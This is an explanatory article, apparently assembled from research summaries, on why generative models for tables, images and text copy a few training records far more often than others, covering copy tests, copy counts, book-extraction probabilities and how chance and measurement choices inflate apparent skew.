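# Why generative models copy a few training records far more often than the rest

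## What it means for a model to copy a training record, and how copies are counted

A generative model is a computer program that produces new items resembling those in its training set, such as photographs, prose, or table rows describing patients or bank customers. Each item in the training set is called a record. Most outputs of a well-trained model don't closely match any record, but some are exact or near-exact copies, and some records are copied much more often than others. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, counted how often each row of a table reappeared among a model's outputs. Most rows rarely reappeared, while a small group reappeared repeatedly.

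Any explanation of why models copy a few training records far more often than the rest depends on what counts as a copy. Researchers use "memorization" to mean several different things, and their tests for it sometimes give different results.

### How the models work

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling the data. One takes a record, say the pixel values of a photograph written out as a long list of numbers, and mixes it with random noise:

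noisy version = √a · record + √(1 − a) · noise

The picture is slightly grainy when a is close to 1 and almost entirely static when a is close to 0. Training adjusts a neural network until it can closely estimate the added noise from the noisy picture. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure static and removes the estimated noise a little at a time.

In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) wrote down the function that minimises the training loss exactly, called the empirical optimum. At each step, it moves the noisy picture towards a weighted average of the training records, with far more weight on the nearer ones. As the noise shrinks, a single record ends up with all the weight, so the empirical optimum can generate only training records. Real networks fall short of this optimum to varying degrees, so they can generate new pictures.

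A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token become large differences over a long passage. If each token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.99, the model produces the whole passage about 60% of the time, but if each has probability 0.9, it does so only about once in 200 attempts.

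Two older designs are still common for tables. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has one network that produces rows and another that classifies rows as real or generated. The first learns to produce rows that the second misclassifies. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each row into a short code and rebuild the row from it, and it generates new rows by decoding random codes.

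### Holding a record, giving it up on request, and producing it unasked

A model can contain information about a training record without ever outputting it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), written for lawyers arguing over whether chatbots infringe copyright, distinguishes memorization, extraction and regurgitation. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model by any means. Extraction occurs when a user deliberately obtains such a copy from the model. Regurgitation occurs whenever the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it, so it includes extraction. Memorization is fixed once training ends, but extraction and regurgitation also depend on the prompt, how the program picks tokens, and any filter placed around the model.

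In principle, the amount of information a model holds about one record can be measured. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure it in bits. They calculate how much shorter an encoding of the record becomes when the model is available, then subtract the reduction in length that a reference model of the general patterns already gives. Without the subtraction, general ability could be counted as memorization. If the training data contain the question "What is 2^100?" with its answer, a model that can do arithmetic may produce the answer without having stored that record. Morris and colleagues conclude that producing a text does not by itself prove memorization.

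Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, think this goes too far. They accept that a match alone proves little, but argue that it becomes good evidence when compared with text the model cannot have memorized. They tested this on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of the language model Llama 3.1 70B. To set a threshold, they took a later book by the same author, removed quotations from older sources, and used the highest score among the remaining passages. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel scored above it. However, only 12.3% of the novel lay in passages that a user would have a 95% chance of obtaining word for word in 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorized text had probabilities as low as 10^-21 per attempt.

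Copying can also be measured in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to extract training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a travel post, and searched a large collection of web text for strings that matched the answers. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Strings that short include many stock phrases. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters.

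Prompting a model with the openings of training texts can reveal many more copies than ordinary prompts do. *Mimir* (2026) describes a language model of under two billion parameters and an audit that compared its outputs with about 141 million training documents. A thousand ordinary prompts produced matches of 50 tokens or more with two documents, while two thousand prompts built from the openings of training texts produced such matches with 847.

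Models can also copy training data without a cleverly designed prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) confirms that natural sentences draw out much less training text than such openings do. But with no prompt, or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much as they did with openings. This matters for the counts for images and tables, because many of them measure the output of diffusion models that take no prompt.

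### Deciding whether an output is a copy

The simplest test for copying is an exact match. For text, the match needs a minimum length, since any two pages of English share short strings. A common choice is 50 tokens, roughly 150 to 200 characters. Cooper and colleagues compared this with a shorter match. They gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them word for word. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages. The false-positive rate, measured on passages from entries dated after training, was 1.84%, about a quarter of the apparent copying. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The longer match finds fewer copies, but each one is much more likely to be real.

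Pictures and tables need something else. As Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, point out, pixels and many table columns take continuous values, so that exact replication means little. A copied photograph with every pixel a shade lighter would fail an exact match. Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, introduced the usual substitute in 2023, the distance-ratio test. For an output x, one finds the nearest and the second-nearest training record and computes

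r(x) = d(x, nearest) / d(x, second nearest)

where d is a distance. The output counts as a copy of its nearest record if r(x) is less than 1/3.

Suppose the training records are three points in the plane, A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (0, 8). An output at (1, 0) is 1 unit from A and 5 from B, its second-nearest record. The ratio of these distances is 0.2, so the output counts as a copy of A. An output at (2, 0) is 2 units from A and 4 from B, so its ratio is 0.5 and it does not count as a copy, although A is still the nearest record. If B moves to (60, 0) and C to (0, 80), the ratio for the output at (2, 0) falls to 2/58, or about 0.03, and it now counts as a copy of A, even though neither the output nor A has moved. This dependence on neighbouring records can distort the counts.

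The threshold of 1/3 is a convention. Gu and colleagues adopt it, saying that it matches human judgements of what looks like a copy. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) requires only that the nearest record be 1.5 times closer than the next, which would count the output at (2, 0) as a copy even before B and C moved. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) also tries 1/6 and 1/12, and at either value the output at (1, 0) no longer counts as a copy. The main trends of that study hold at these stricter thresholds, but the number of copies in any study depends on the threshold.

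It depends on the distance too. For images, researchers mostly use the ordinary straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. A table may mix ages and incomes with occupations and marital statuses, and in their 2024 paper Fang and colleagues combine the two kinds of column as follows:

d = (rescaled distance over the numerical columns + number of categorical columns that differ) / (number of columns)

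The rescaling keeps the numerical part between 0 and 1, so all the numerical columns together can add no more to the distance than one mismatched category does. Two rows of five columns that differ only in occupation are 1/5 apart. A generated row with only the occupation wrong is therefore about as far from the original as one with badly wrong numbers throughout.

### Counting the copies

Given a test for whether an output copies a record, we can count copies across the whole model or for each record. The memorization ratio is the share of all the model's outputs that count as copies of some record. The copy count is the number of times a particular record i occurs among the outputs, which Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) write as F(i) in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*.

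The table shows a hypothetical example with five records, A to E, and two models that each generate ten outputs. For each output, it gives the nearest record and the ratio r, with copies in bold.

| Output | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A, 0.10** | **A, 0.08** |
| 2 | **B, 0.25** | **A, 0.12** |
| 3 | C, 0.71 | C, 0.64 |
| 4 | **C, 0.30** | **A, 0.21** |
| 5 | D, 0.88 | E, 0.90 |
| 6 | **D, 0.15** | B, 0.45 |
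| 7 | **E, 0.22** | **A, 0.05** |
| 8 | A, 0.52 | D, 0.77 |
| 9 | B, 0.40 | **A, 0.30** |
| 10 | E, 0.67 | B, 0.58 |

Five of the ten outputs are copies in each column, so both models have a memorization ratio of 50%. Under model P every record has a copy count of 1, while under model Q record A has a copy count of 5 and the others have 0. If these were patient records, the two models would pose quite different problems despite having the same ratio. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the ratios it reports do not measure how many distinct records the outputs copy.

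The ratio determines the average copy count, which equals the ratio times the number of outputs divided by the number of records. Both models above have an average of 1. In their 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues generated as many rows as the training table held, so the average equals the ratio. TabSyn, an existing diffusion model they tested, settled at a ratio of about 20% on one table, or 0.2 copies per record on average. Those copies could be spread evenly over many rows, concentrated almost entirely in a handful, or distributed in some way between the two. Counts also grow with the number of outputs, so comparing studies requires a rate. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) assign each output to its nearest record and compute a memorization rate for every record.

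The share of outputs that are copies ranges from none to nearly all. Gu and colleagues trained a standard image model on the 50,000 small pictures in CIFAR-10 and found no copies among 10,000 outputs. When they cut the training set to 1,000 pictures and trained for longer, more than 90% of the outputs were copies.

Neither number says whether the record caused its own copies. A form letter may come out of a model that never had this particular letter in its training set, because a thousand others like it were there. Counterfactual memorization addresses this by comparing models trained with a record and models trained without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

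mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. They trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that every document was in the training set of about 100 models and missing from about 300. A press report printed in capital letters scored 0.65: having it in the training set raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A stock-market notice written to a template, with near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, scored 0.04.

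For diffusion models, Sule and colleagues replace accuracy with the logarithm of the probability of generating the record. A difference of 2.3 then means that including the record in training made the model about ten times as likely to generate it. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) prefers this kind of score, which compares models trained with and without the record, to nearest-neighbour tests for judging individual records, because those tests need a meaningful measure of distance and their results vary with the outputs sampled. Computing the score requires training many models or accepting an approximation.

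A record can have a high copy count and a low counterfactual memorization score, as the form letter does, or the reverse. If adding a record to the training set raises its probability from 10^-30 to 10^-15, its score is very high, but it is still too improbable for anyone to ever find a copy.

### Two meanings of "long tail"

The literature on uneven copying uses the phrase "long tail" for two different things. In Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization in machine learning, the long tail lies in the data: a few kinds of record are common, and a great many kinds are rare. The survey sets out a theory by Vitaly Feldman on which a model must memorize some of the rare, atypical records if it is to do well on other rare cases. When Fang and colleagues call their results long-tailed in the 2025 paper, they mean the copy counts: most records have few copies or none,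 and a few records have very many. (Aerni and colleagues use the term in yet another way, for the lengths of the strings that chatbots reproduce.)

Although "long tail" is used for both the training data and the copy counts, the definitions don't imply that the most copied records are the rare ones. A heavily copied record could be an unusual one with no neighbours, a text that occurs a thousand times in the training data, or a row so ordinary that the model keeps generating it. We need evidence to tell whether the long tail in the data produces the skew in the copy counts.

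## How uneven copying is in tables, images and books

To measure how unevenly models copy table rows and small photographs, researchers have generated thousands of outputs and counted the copies of each record. For books, they have mostly calculated the probability that a model continues a passage word for word. This probability is a different quantity from a count, and it can reveal far rarer copying.

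### Table rows

In 2025, Fang and colleagues counted copies in the output of TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables that mix numbers and categories. They trained it on three public tables. Adult contains US census answers from 1994, such as age, occupation and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Default describes credit-card clients in Taiwan, and Shoppers describes visits to shopping websites. To compute the memorization ratio, they generated as many rows as the training set had and applied the usual distance-ratio test.

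| Table | Training rows | Memorization ratio | Average copies per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28,943 | 31.0% | 0.31 |
| Default | 24,000 | 19.3% | 0.19 |
| Shoppers | 9,864 | 31.4% | 0.31 |

The ratios are averages over five runs, which differed little. On the same tables, a GAN and a VAE had ratios comparable to the diffusion models', between 13% and 22% for the GAN and between 17% and 31% for the VAE.

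A copy in this sense can differ visibly from the original. Fang and colleagues give an example from Adult, the record of a divorced woman of 42 who worked 42 hours a week in sales. The generated row beside it matches in every categorical column, but the age is 55 and the working week is 68 hours. Such errors add little to a distance like the one in their 2024 paper, which gives numerical columns little weight.

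Fang and colleagues show the skew in the copy counts with a histogram. They don't report what share of the copies comes from the most copied rows, fit a curve to the counts, or state how many outputs the histogram covers. From their description, the most copied row could have five copies or five hundred.

Part of the skew also arises because there are fewer copies than training rows. If a model generates as many outputs as there are training rows and 31% of the outputs are copies, at least 69% of the rows are never copied, even if the model copies no row twice.

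To test how much the most-copied rows matter, Fang and colleagues removed either random rows or the rows with the highest copy counts from Adult, then retrained TabDDPM. With the full table, the memorization ratio in this experiment was 31.33%.

| Share of rows removed | Ratio after removing random rows | Ratio after removing the most-copied rows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.82% | 26.12% |
| 10% | 26.35% | 19.35% |
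| 20% | 27.63% | 19.86% |

At all three levels, removing the most-copied rows left a ratio six to eight percentage points lower than removing the same number at random. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Fang and colleagues give no error bars for these runs, and the ratios after random removal differed by more than five points, with no consistent trend as more rows were removed. Removing a random 10% of the table gave about as low a ratio as removing the most-copied 5%. Removing the most-copied 20% lowered the ratio no further than removing the most-copied 10%.

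Relative to the baseline, the ratio fell by 17% without the top 5% of rows, by 38% without the top 10% and by 37% without the top 20%. These falls can't be shares of the copying. The rows are ranked by copy count, so if the top 5% accounted for 17% of the copies, the next 5% could account for at most another 17%. But the ratio fell by a further 22% of its baseline value when the next 5% were also left out.

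A more informative comparison is with the least skewed case, in which no row has more than one copy, so 31.33% of the rows have one each and the rest have none. (This assumes that the ranking used as many outputs as training rows, as the ratios did.) The top 5% of rows would then hold 5/31.33, or 16%, of the copies, the top 10% would hold 32%, and the top 20% would hold 64%. The first two falls in the experiment, 17% and 38%, are only slightly larger than the corresponding shares, and the third is much smaller.

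The third figure also means that copying moved to other rows. On the same assumption, copies of rows outside the top fifth made up at most 11% of the outputs before the removal. Afterwards, they made up almost 20%. So the experiment is some evidence that certain rows are copied more often than others, but weak evidence that a few rows are copied very often.

The same paper also measures the share of generated rows that lie closer to the training rows than to real rows kept out of training, and the results cast doubt on the counts. An even split would be 50%. For TabDDPM on Adult, the share was 51.6%. It should have been about 66% if 31% of the outputs were close copies of training rows and the rest split evenly. The mismatch is larger on Wilt, a small table describing patches of vegetation in satellite images, where the memorization ratio was 98.5% but the share was only 52.5%. Many of the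 outputs that pass the distance-ratio test may be ordinary rows that happen to lie near one training row and far from the next.

### Photographs

Sule and colleagues counted copies of photographs in a simpler setting, using celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. They trained one diffusion model on 128 portraits and another on 10,240, generated 10,000 images at a time and applied the same test. With 128 portraits, the number of copies began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, and copies soon made up nearly all the outputs. With 10,240, copying began only after about 100,000 steps, and copies made up around 23% of the outputs when training ended.

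Sule and colleagues report that once copying is heavy, the model reproduces every training image, but some more often than others. They don't say which of the two models this describes, but it must be the one trained on 128 portraits, since 10,000 outputs can't include copies of all 10,240 images used to train the other. Nearly all the outputs count as copies, so each portrait is copied about 78 times on average. They plot the count for each portrait but give no range in the text, so the size of the differences remains unclear.

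Unlike in the tables, however, no portrait has a copy count of zero. When most records have no copies, this may be partly because the researchers generated few outputs per record. Adult had one output per training row, while this experiment had 78 per portrait.

The same authors also trained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels in colour. They used six training sets of increasing size and again generated 10,000 images from each model. The ratios below come from the examples that they chose to illustrate heavy copying. The first two are from the earliest checkpoint at which at least 95% of the outputs were copies, the next three are peaks, and the last is from an isolated checkpoint with a few copies. (In their main text, Sule and colleagues write that every model but the last reached 100%, which doesn't fit the lower peaks in their appendix.)

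| Training images | Memorization ratio | Average copies per image |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.8% | 78 |
| 256 | 95.5% | 37 |
| 512 | 85.0% | 17 |
| 1,024 | 19.9% | 1.9 |
| 2,048 | 0.57% | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 0.03% | 0.0007 |

The highest copy count for any single image tends to be larger when the training set is smaller. The average rises too, so a higher maximum doesn't by itself show that copying is more uneven. A maximum of 100 copies would be about 1.3 times an average of 78, but more than 3,000 times an average of 0.03.

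With the largest training set, of 4,096 photographs, only three of the 10,000 outputs counted as copies, and at least two of them copied the same photograph. The two outputs that came closest to counting as copies, but didn't, were also nearest to one of the copied photographs. If the model were equally likely to copy each photograph, the chance that any two of three copies would match the same one would be about 1 in 1,400. Three copies from one checkpoint are too few to describe a distribution, but they suggest that copying can be uneven even when it is very rare, as it is in models trained on more data.

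### Passages and whole books

Researchers can measure copying from books without generating any text, by using a language model's token probabilities to calculate the chance that it continues a passage word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

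They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of ten characters, which yields about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. They called a passage extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts on average. To reach 0.1% over 50 tokens, the model must give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%.

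The researchers tested the 0.1% threshold on books published after the models were trained. The only passages that reached it were copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places. The novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* has about 62,000 overlapping passages. Apart from such notices and quotations, its most probable passage had a chance of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion of being generated. Passages above 0.1% are therefore very unlikely to have been guessed by luck.

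The 200 books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including books by authors who were suing Meta, very popular titles and more obscure ones. They expected popular books to be memorized more, so the share of heavily memorized books among the 200 is not an estimate for the whole collection.

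Only about 0.6% of random passages tested from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. That low average could describe a model that has memorized a sentence or two of every book, or one that has memorized a few books in full and almost nothing of the rest.

To tell these apart, Cooper and colleagues computed each book's "extraction coverage", which is the share of its characters that fall within at least one 50-token continuation whose probability is above a chosen level. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Pythia 12B is a smaller research model. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

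| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | Coverage at 10% or more | Coverage at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
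| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

How unevenly a model memorizes books depends on the model as well as on the books. In Llama 3.1 70B, Harry Potter scores more than 200 times as high as *Sandman Slim* at every level. In Pythia the gap is negligible, and *Sandman Slim* scores slightly above Harry Potter at the two higher levels.

At the 0.1% threshold, about 96% of Harry Potter and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* are extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. For 54% of *1984*, a user who supplied the right 50-token opening would need about four attempts or fewer on average to extract the text that follows. Among the randomly drawn books, Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* reaches 49%. Most of the 200 books stay below 2%, and for some, such as the play *M. Butterfly*, almost nothing but the copyright notice is extractable from any of the models.

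Measuring coverage makes memorization look more complete than counting passages would. Each character lies within roughly fifteen to twenty overlapping continuations, and it counts as covered if any one of them is extractable. So the 0.6% for random passages and the 96% for Harry Potter can't be compared directly. But the same rule applies to *M. Butterfly* and *Sandman Slim*, so it can't explain the differences between books.

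The length of the opening matters more, because it changes the ranking of the books. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. For some other books, it covers almost nothing however long the opening. *Beloved* therefore looks lightly memorized with the shorter openings and heavily memorized with the longer ones, while Harry Potter ranks near the top with both.

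Different models memorize different amounts of the same book. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are about as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but they memorized only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Within Meta's own series, newer models typically memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size, although all of them were trained on Books3. But the seven largest models all memorized the same two stretches of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear in many places online.

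These tests give the model the real opening of every passage, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that it can produce a book in one piece. Cooper and colleagues tested this with Harry Potter. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter and let it continue from its own output, supplying only chapter headings when it stopped. It produced a near-exact copy of the whole novel, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

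### Near-copies, commercial models and other ways of generating text

Exact matching could exaggerate the unevenness. If a model tends to reproduce a passage with one comma out of place, the exact continuation may have a probability of zero, so the model appears never to copy the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how often this happens. They added up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. There are too many to check them all, so they searched only the most probable ones, and their totals are therefore lower bounds.

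Counting near-copies as well as exact copies made 1,606 more passages of *The Great Gatsby* extractable from Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of them, the exact continuation had a probability of zero. The differences were often trivial. In one passage, the model put a space after a dash where the original has none, and the near-copies of that passage had a combined probability of 78%.

Counting near-copies turns some apparent zeros into high values, but most of the unevenness remains. Cooper and colleagues also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. Including near-copies raised the share of extractable passages only from 1.42% to 2.57%. Exact matching understates copying most for larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, near-copies added 76 passages for the smallest Llama 2 model and 21 times as many for the largest.

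These are all open-weight models, and most are several generations old. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang extended the work on books to commercial systems in 2026. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that Ahmed's team found these systems reproduce substantial portions of copyrighted books nearly word for word under some conditions. Commercial systems therefore also copy some books heavily, though this finding alone doesn't show how copying differs from book to book.

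Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models. Such a model starts with blanks for the missing tokens and fills in several at each step. It can't use the tokens it is filling in during a step to help choose one another, but it can use those from earlier steps. If more correct context never lowers the chance of a correct guess, then using more and smaller steps makes an exact copy more likely. Their experiments support this. The probability of extracting a passage therefore depends on how the program generates text as well as on what the model has stored. In tests with matching openings, Luo and colleagues also found that diffusion language models leaked substantially less personal information than ordinary ones.

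### Frequencies and probabilities

The studies count different things, and only some of their results are frequencies.

| Material | What the researchers measured | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Table rows | Number of generated rows that the distance-ratio test assigns to each training row | Frequency |
| Photographs | Number of generated images that the same test assigns to each training image | Frequency |
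| Passages from books and Wikipedia | Chance that the model continues a given opening exactly, or nearly so | Probability |
| Whole books | Share of the text within passages above a chosen probability | Share based on probabilities |

A book with 90% coverage is not one that appears in 90% of outputs, or even one that appears often. For a passage to turn up in ordinary use, its opening has to come up first:

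expected copies = number of outputs × chance that the opening comes up × chance that the model continues it exactly

The book studies measure only the last factor. Suppose two passages each have a 50% chance of exact continuation, but users quote the opening of one a thousand times as often. The model will produce that passage about a thousand times as often, even though both have the same extraction probability. Actual copying from books could therefore be more uneven than the coverage figures suggest, particularly if the best-memorized books are also the ones people quote most.

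The counts for rows and photographs reflect every factor that affects copying, because they are based on the model's outputs. But they are poor at distinguishing low copying rates. A record that the model copies once in a million outputs and one that it copies once in a trillion will both almost always have a count of zero in a sample of 10,000. The calculated probabilities for text can separate such cases. The counts for Adult are coarser still, with about one output per training row. A row that the model copies on average once in every 30,000 outputs would have no copies in more than a third of such samples.

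## How much of the skew could be chance or an effect of the measuring method

A diffusion model that reached the exact minimum of its training loss would produce only copies, and it would copy every unique record equally often. Exact minimization therefore cannot explain the skew in real copy counts. Part of the skew may be chance in which outputs a model generates, and part may come from the test used to identify copies.

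### Why exact learning gives equal copy counts

At noise level a, a training step picks one of the n records at random, say x_i, and turns it into x = √a · x_i + √(1 − a) · noise. The loss is the squared error of the network's noise estimate. For any given x, the best estimate is the average of all the noise values that could have produced it, weighted by their probabilities. Each record implies one such noise value, so the remaining problem is how probable each record is, given x. The noise is Gaussian and every record is equally likely to be picked, so Bayes' rule gives record i the weight

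w_i(x) = exp(−|x − √a · x_i|² / 2(1 − a)) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all n records)

The best estimate of the clean record is then w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) shows that under overwhelming noise all the weights are equal, so the estimate is the average of the whole training set.

The noisy versions of all the records together have a probability density p_a, which is the sum of n equal Gaussian bumps, one centred on each √a · x_i. The best noise estimate, divided by −√(1 − a), is exactly the gradient of log p_a, which researchers call the score. Merger and Goldt reach the same result by minimising the loss directly. Generation follows this gradient from pure noise back to a clean output. If the gradient is exact and the steps are small enough, the partly cleaned outputs have density p_a at every noise level. As a approaches 1, the bumps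 narrow to points, and each point still holds 1/n of the probability. The model therefore returns each unique record with probability 1/n, whether it is isolated or has many close neighbours.

In the exact solution, a record that occurs m times among n training records is copied with probability m/n rather than 1/n. Labels can also make the probabilities unequal, because when a model generates for a given label, the exact solution averages only over records with that label. If users request two labels equally often, and one has 10 records and the other 1,000, the model copies each record under the first label 100 times as often as each record under the second. Without duplicates or labels, any real preference for some records must come from imperfect learning.

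### How uneven the counts would be by chance

Even if a model copies every record at the same rate, the counts in a finite sample differ. When copies fall on records at random, with an average of λ per record, the share of records with exactly k copies is close to λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!, the Poisson distribution. For TabDDPM on the Adult table, λ was about 0.31. Chance alone would then distribute the copies over the 28,943 training rows roughly like this:

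| Copies of the row | Expected number of rows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21,228 |
| 1 | 6,581 |
| 2 | 1,020 |
| 3 | 105 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 or more | 0.5 |

Chance alone would produce a long tail, with about 73% of the rows having no copies and the most-copied tenth having 46% of all copies. The long tail that Fang and colleagues describe is therefore as consistent with chance as with a real preference. A single row with eight copies would be enough to rule out pure chance, which would produce such a row in only about one experiment in 20,000, but they don't report the highest count.

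With more outputs, chance alone would spread the copies more evenly. With ten outputs per training row, λ would be 3.1, and the top tenth of rows would hold about 21% of the copies by chance. With a hundred, it would hold about 13%, close to the 10% expected if every row were copied equally often. Sule and colleagues' celebrity portraits are therefore a better test. If 10,000 copies fall at random on 128 portraits, each portrait gets 78 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, and the counts should run from the mid-50s to about 100. A portrait with 150 copies would be far outside that range.

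Much of the apparent concentration comes from using the same outputs to choose the top records and measure their share, because records copied often only by chance end up in the top group. The remedy is to choose the top records from one batch of outputs and count their copies in a second batch from the same model. The table shows what this would do on Adult, with as many outputs in each batch as there are rows in the dataset. In the first case, the model copies all rows at the same rate. In the second, it copies a tenth of them ten times as often as the rest.

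| Share of copies held by the top tenth | Equal rates | A tenth copied ten times as often |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 53% |
| Picked and counted on the same batch | 46% | 63% |
| Picked on one batch, counted on another | 10% | 32% |

A second batch removes the exaggeration completely when there is no real skew. If the skew is real, a small first batch misses many of the rows the model is most likely to copy, so the second count comes out too low. A larger first batch brings that count closer to the true value.

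The removal experiment by Fang and colleagues comes close to this check, because they ranked the rows using one model's outputs and measured the effect of removing them on another model. Removing the top rows lowered the memorization ratio more than removing random rows did, which would not be expected if the ranking were pure luck. The results lack error bars, but they are better evidence than the histogram that some lasting property of the rows affects their counts.

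The same arithmetic may explain why removing the top 20% achieved no more than removing the top 10%. With an average of 0.31 copies per row, rows with two or more copies can make up at most 15.5% of the table. The top 20% must therefore include rows with one copy or none, and thousands of other rows have the same counts.

None of this affects the results for books, which come from calculated probabilities, not from sampled outputs or nearest neighbours. The gap between Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B is a real difference in what the model can reproduce.

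### The region in which an output counts as a copy

A second batch can't correct a test that favours the same records every time. The distance-ratio test counts an output x as a copy of record A if x is less than a third as far from A as from the next record, B. Put A at the origin and B at distance D. Squaring |x| < |x − B| / 3 gives

9|x|² < |x|² − 2x·B + D²

which rearranges to

|x + B/8| < 3D/8

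The outputs that count as copies of A therefore fill a ball of radius 3D/8, which extends D/4 from A towards B and D/2 in the opposite direction. Every other record defines a ball around A in the same way, and an output must lie inside all of them to count as a copy of A.

Isolated records have larger regions. Doubling D makes the region four times as large in two dimensions and about a thousand times as large in ten. An exact duplicate shrinks the region to nothing, because every output is equally far from both versions and the ratio can't fall below 1/3. A duplicated record therefore has a copy count of zero however often the model reproduces it, unless researchers merge identical records first. Near-duplicates have almost the same effect, since an output must be extremely close to one of them to count.

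A larger copy region doesn't necessarily collect more accidental matches. Suppose a model copies nothing and its outputs are fresh draws from the data distribution. An isolated record has a large region because few data points fall nearby, but few fresh draws fall nearby either. If the density is roughly constant around a record, the ball that just reaches its nearest neighbour holds about 1/n of the probability on average, in dense and sparse areas alike. The copy region is a fraction of that ball, so the effects of region size and density cancel on average. They don't cancel for every record, because some records in dense areas happen to have a distant nearest neighbour, and the density around an outlier can change sharply over the distance D.

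The same reasoning gives the share of fresh draws that the test would wrongly count as copies. Suppose the second-nearest record is at distance R from an output. The nearest record is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius R around the output. The chance that it lies within R/3 is (1/3)^d in d dimensions:

| Dimensions in which the data vary locally | Fresh draws counted as copies |
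|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% |

This share doesn't depend on the number of training records. Accidental matches should be negligible for photographs, which vary in many ways at once, but may not be for tables.

Real data tend to be less regular than this calculation assumes, so the safest baseline is the same test run on real records that the model never saw. Merger and Goldt ran it on generated images and on held-out photographs. For each image, they computed log(d₂/d₁), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images, and averaged it over the images nearest to each training image. The average rose steadily with how isolated the training image was for generated images, but stayed nearly flat for held-out photographs, so the positions of the training images alone can't explain the rise.

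But a rise of this kind doesn't show that a model generates isolated records more often. Kaiser and Kollmann represent an imperfect model by blurring every training point with the same amount of Gaussian noise. This model still starts from each record equally often, but its output lands some distance e from that record. In many dimensions, a random shift is nearly at right angles to the direction of any given neighbour, so the output is about √(e² + D²) from a neighbour at distance D from the record. The output counts as a copy only if D is more than √8, or about 2.8, times e.

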